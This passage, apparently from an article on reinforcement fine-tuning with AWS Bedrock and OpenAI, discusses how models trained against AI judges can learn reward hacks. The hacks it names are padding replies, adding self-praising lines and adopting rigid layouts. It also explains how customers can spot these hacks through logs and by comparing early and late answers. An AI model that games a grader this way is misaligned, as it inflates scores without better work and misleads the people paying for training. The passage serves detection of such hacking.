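A stronger model can do more of the real task, so it has less need for shortcuts. But it may also produce shortcuts more easily, such as the rigid layout that the small model in CHERRL had difficulty producing. Model size made little difference to the exploitation rate in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, but we can only guess whether that holds for stronger commercial models.

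How far the score can still rise may matter more than the model's strength. If a strong model's honest replies already pass a pass/fail judge, padding can't raise their score. On the refund company's ten-point scale, honest replies might average 7, so the model could gain up to three points by sounding more professional.

With only 100 prompts, a model may memorise what works for each one. The validation score would show this, because memorised answers don't help with new prompts. A small set is also easier for the customer to check, since a support manager could read one reply to each prompt in an afternoon.

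For larger datasets, AWS offers an option for Nova that chooses which prompts to train on. The model predicts how widely its scores will vary on each prompt, and the service favours prompts with a wide spread. One guess is that this could reduce the number of near-ties, in which a tiny bias gets full weight. Another is that it could favour some biases. If a self-praising line adds two points and appears in half the replies to a request, that request will also have a wide spread, and the service may choose similar requests more often.

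AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs* describes built-in detection that ends a job early if training has converged. If the detection relies on the reward, it might stop a job before a slow-developing trick appears, such as the self-praise that took hold after 460 steps in CHERRL. But once a trick starts to raise the reward, the job will look as though it is still improving.

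The most useful difference may be what the customer can see. On Bedrock, a customer who writes a grading function receives every sampled answer and can save it with its score, which is enough to repeat the comparison of early and late answers that exposed the hacking in CHERRL. OpenAI's service logs the model's answers to the test prompts during training, so its remaining customers can make a similar comparison on a smaller sample.

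Padding is even easier to spot, because AWS's training logs for Nova include the average answer length. If the refund model's replies grew from 60 words to 140 while the judge's score rose, the company could read a few dozen of them before paying for more training.
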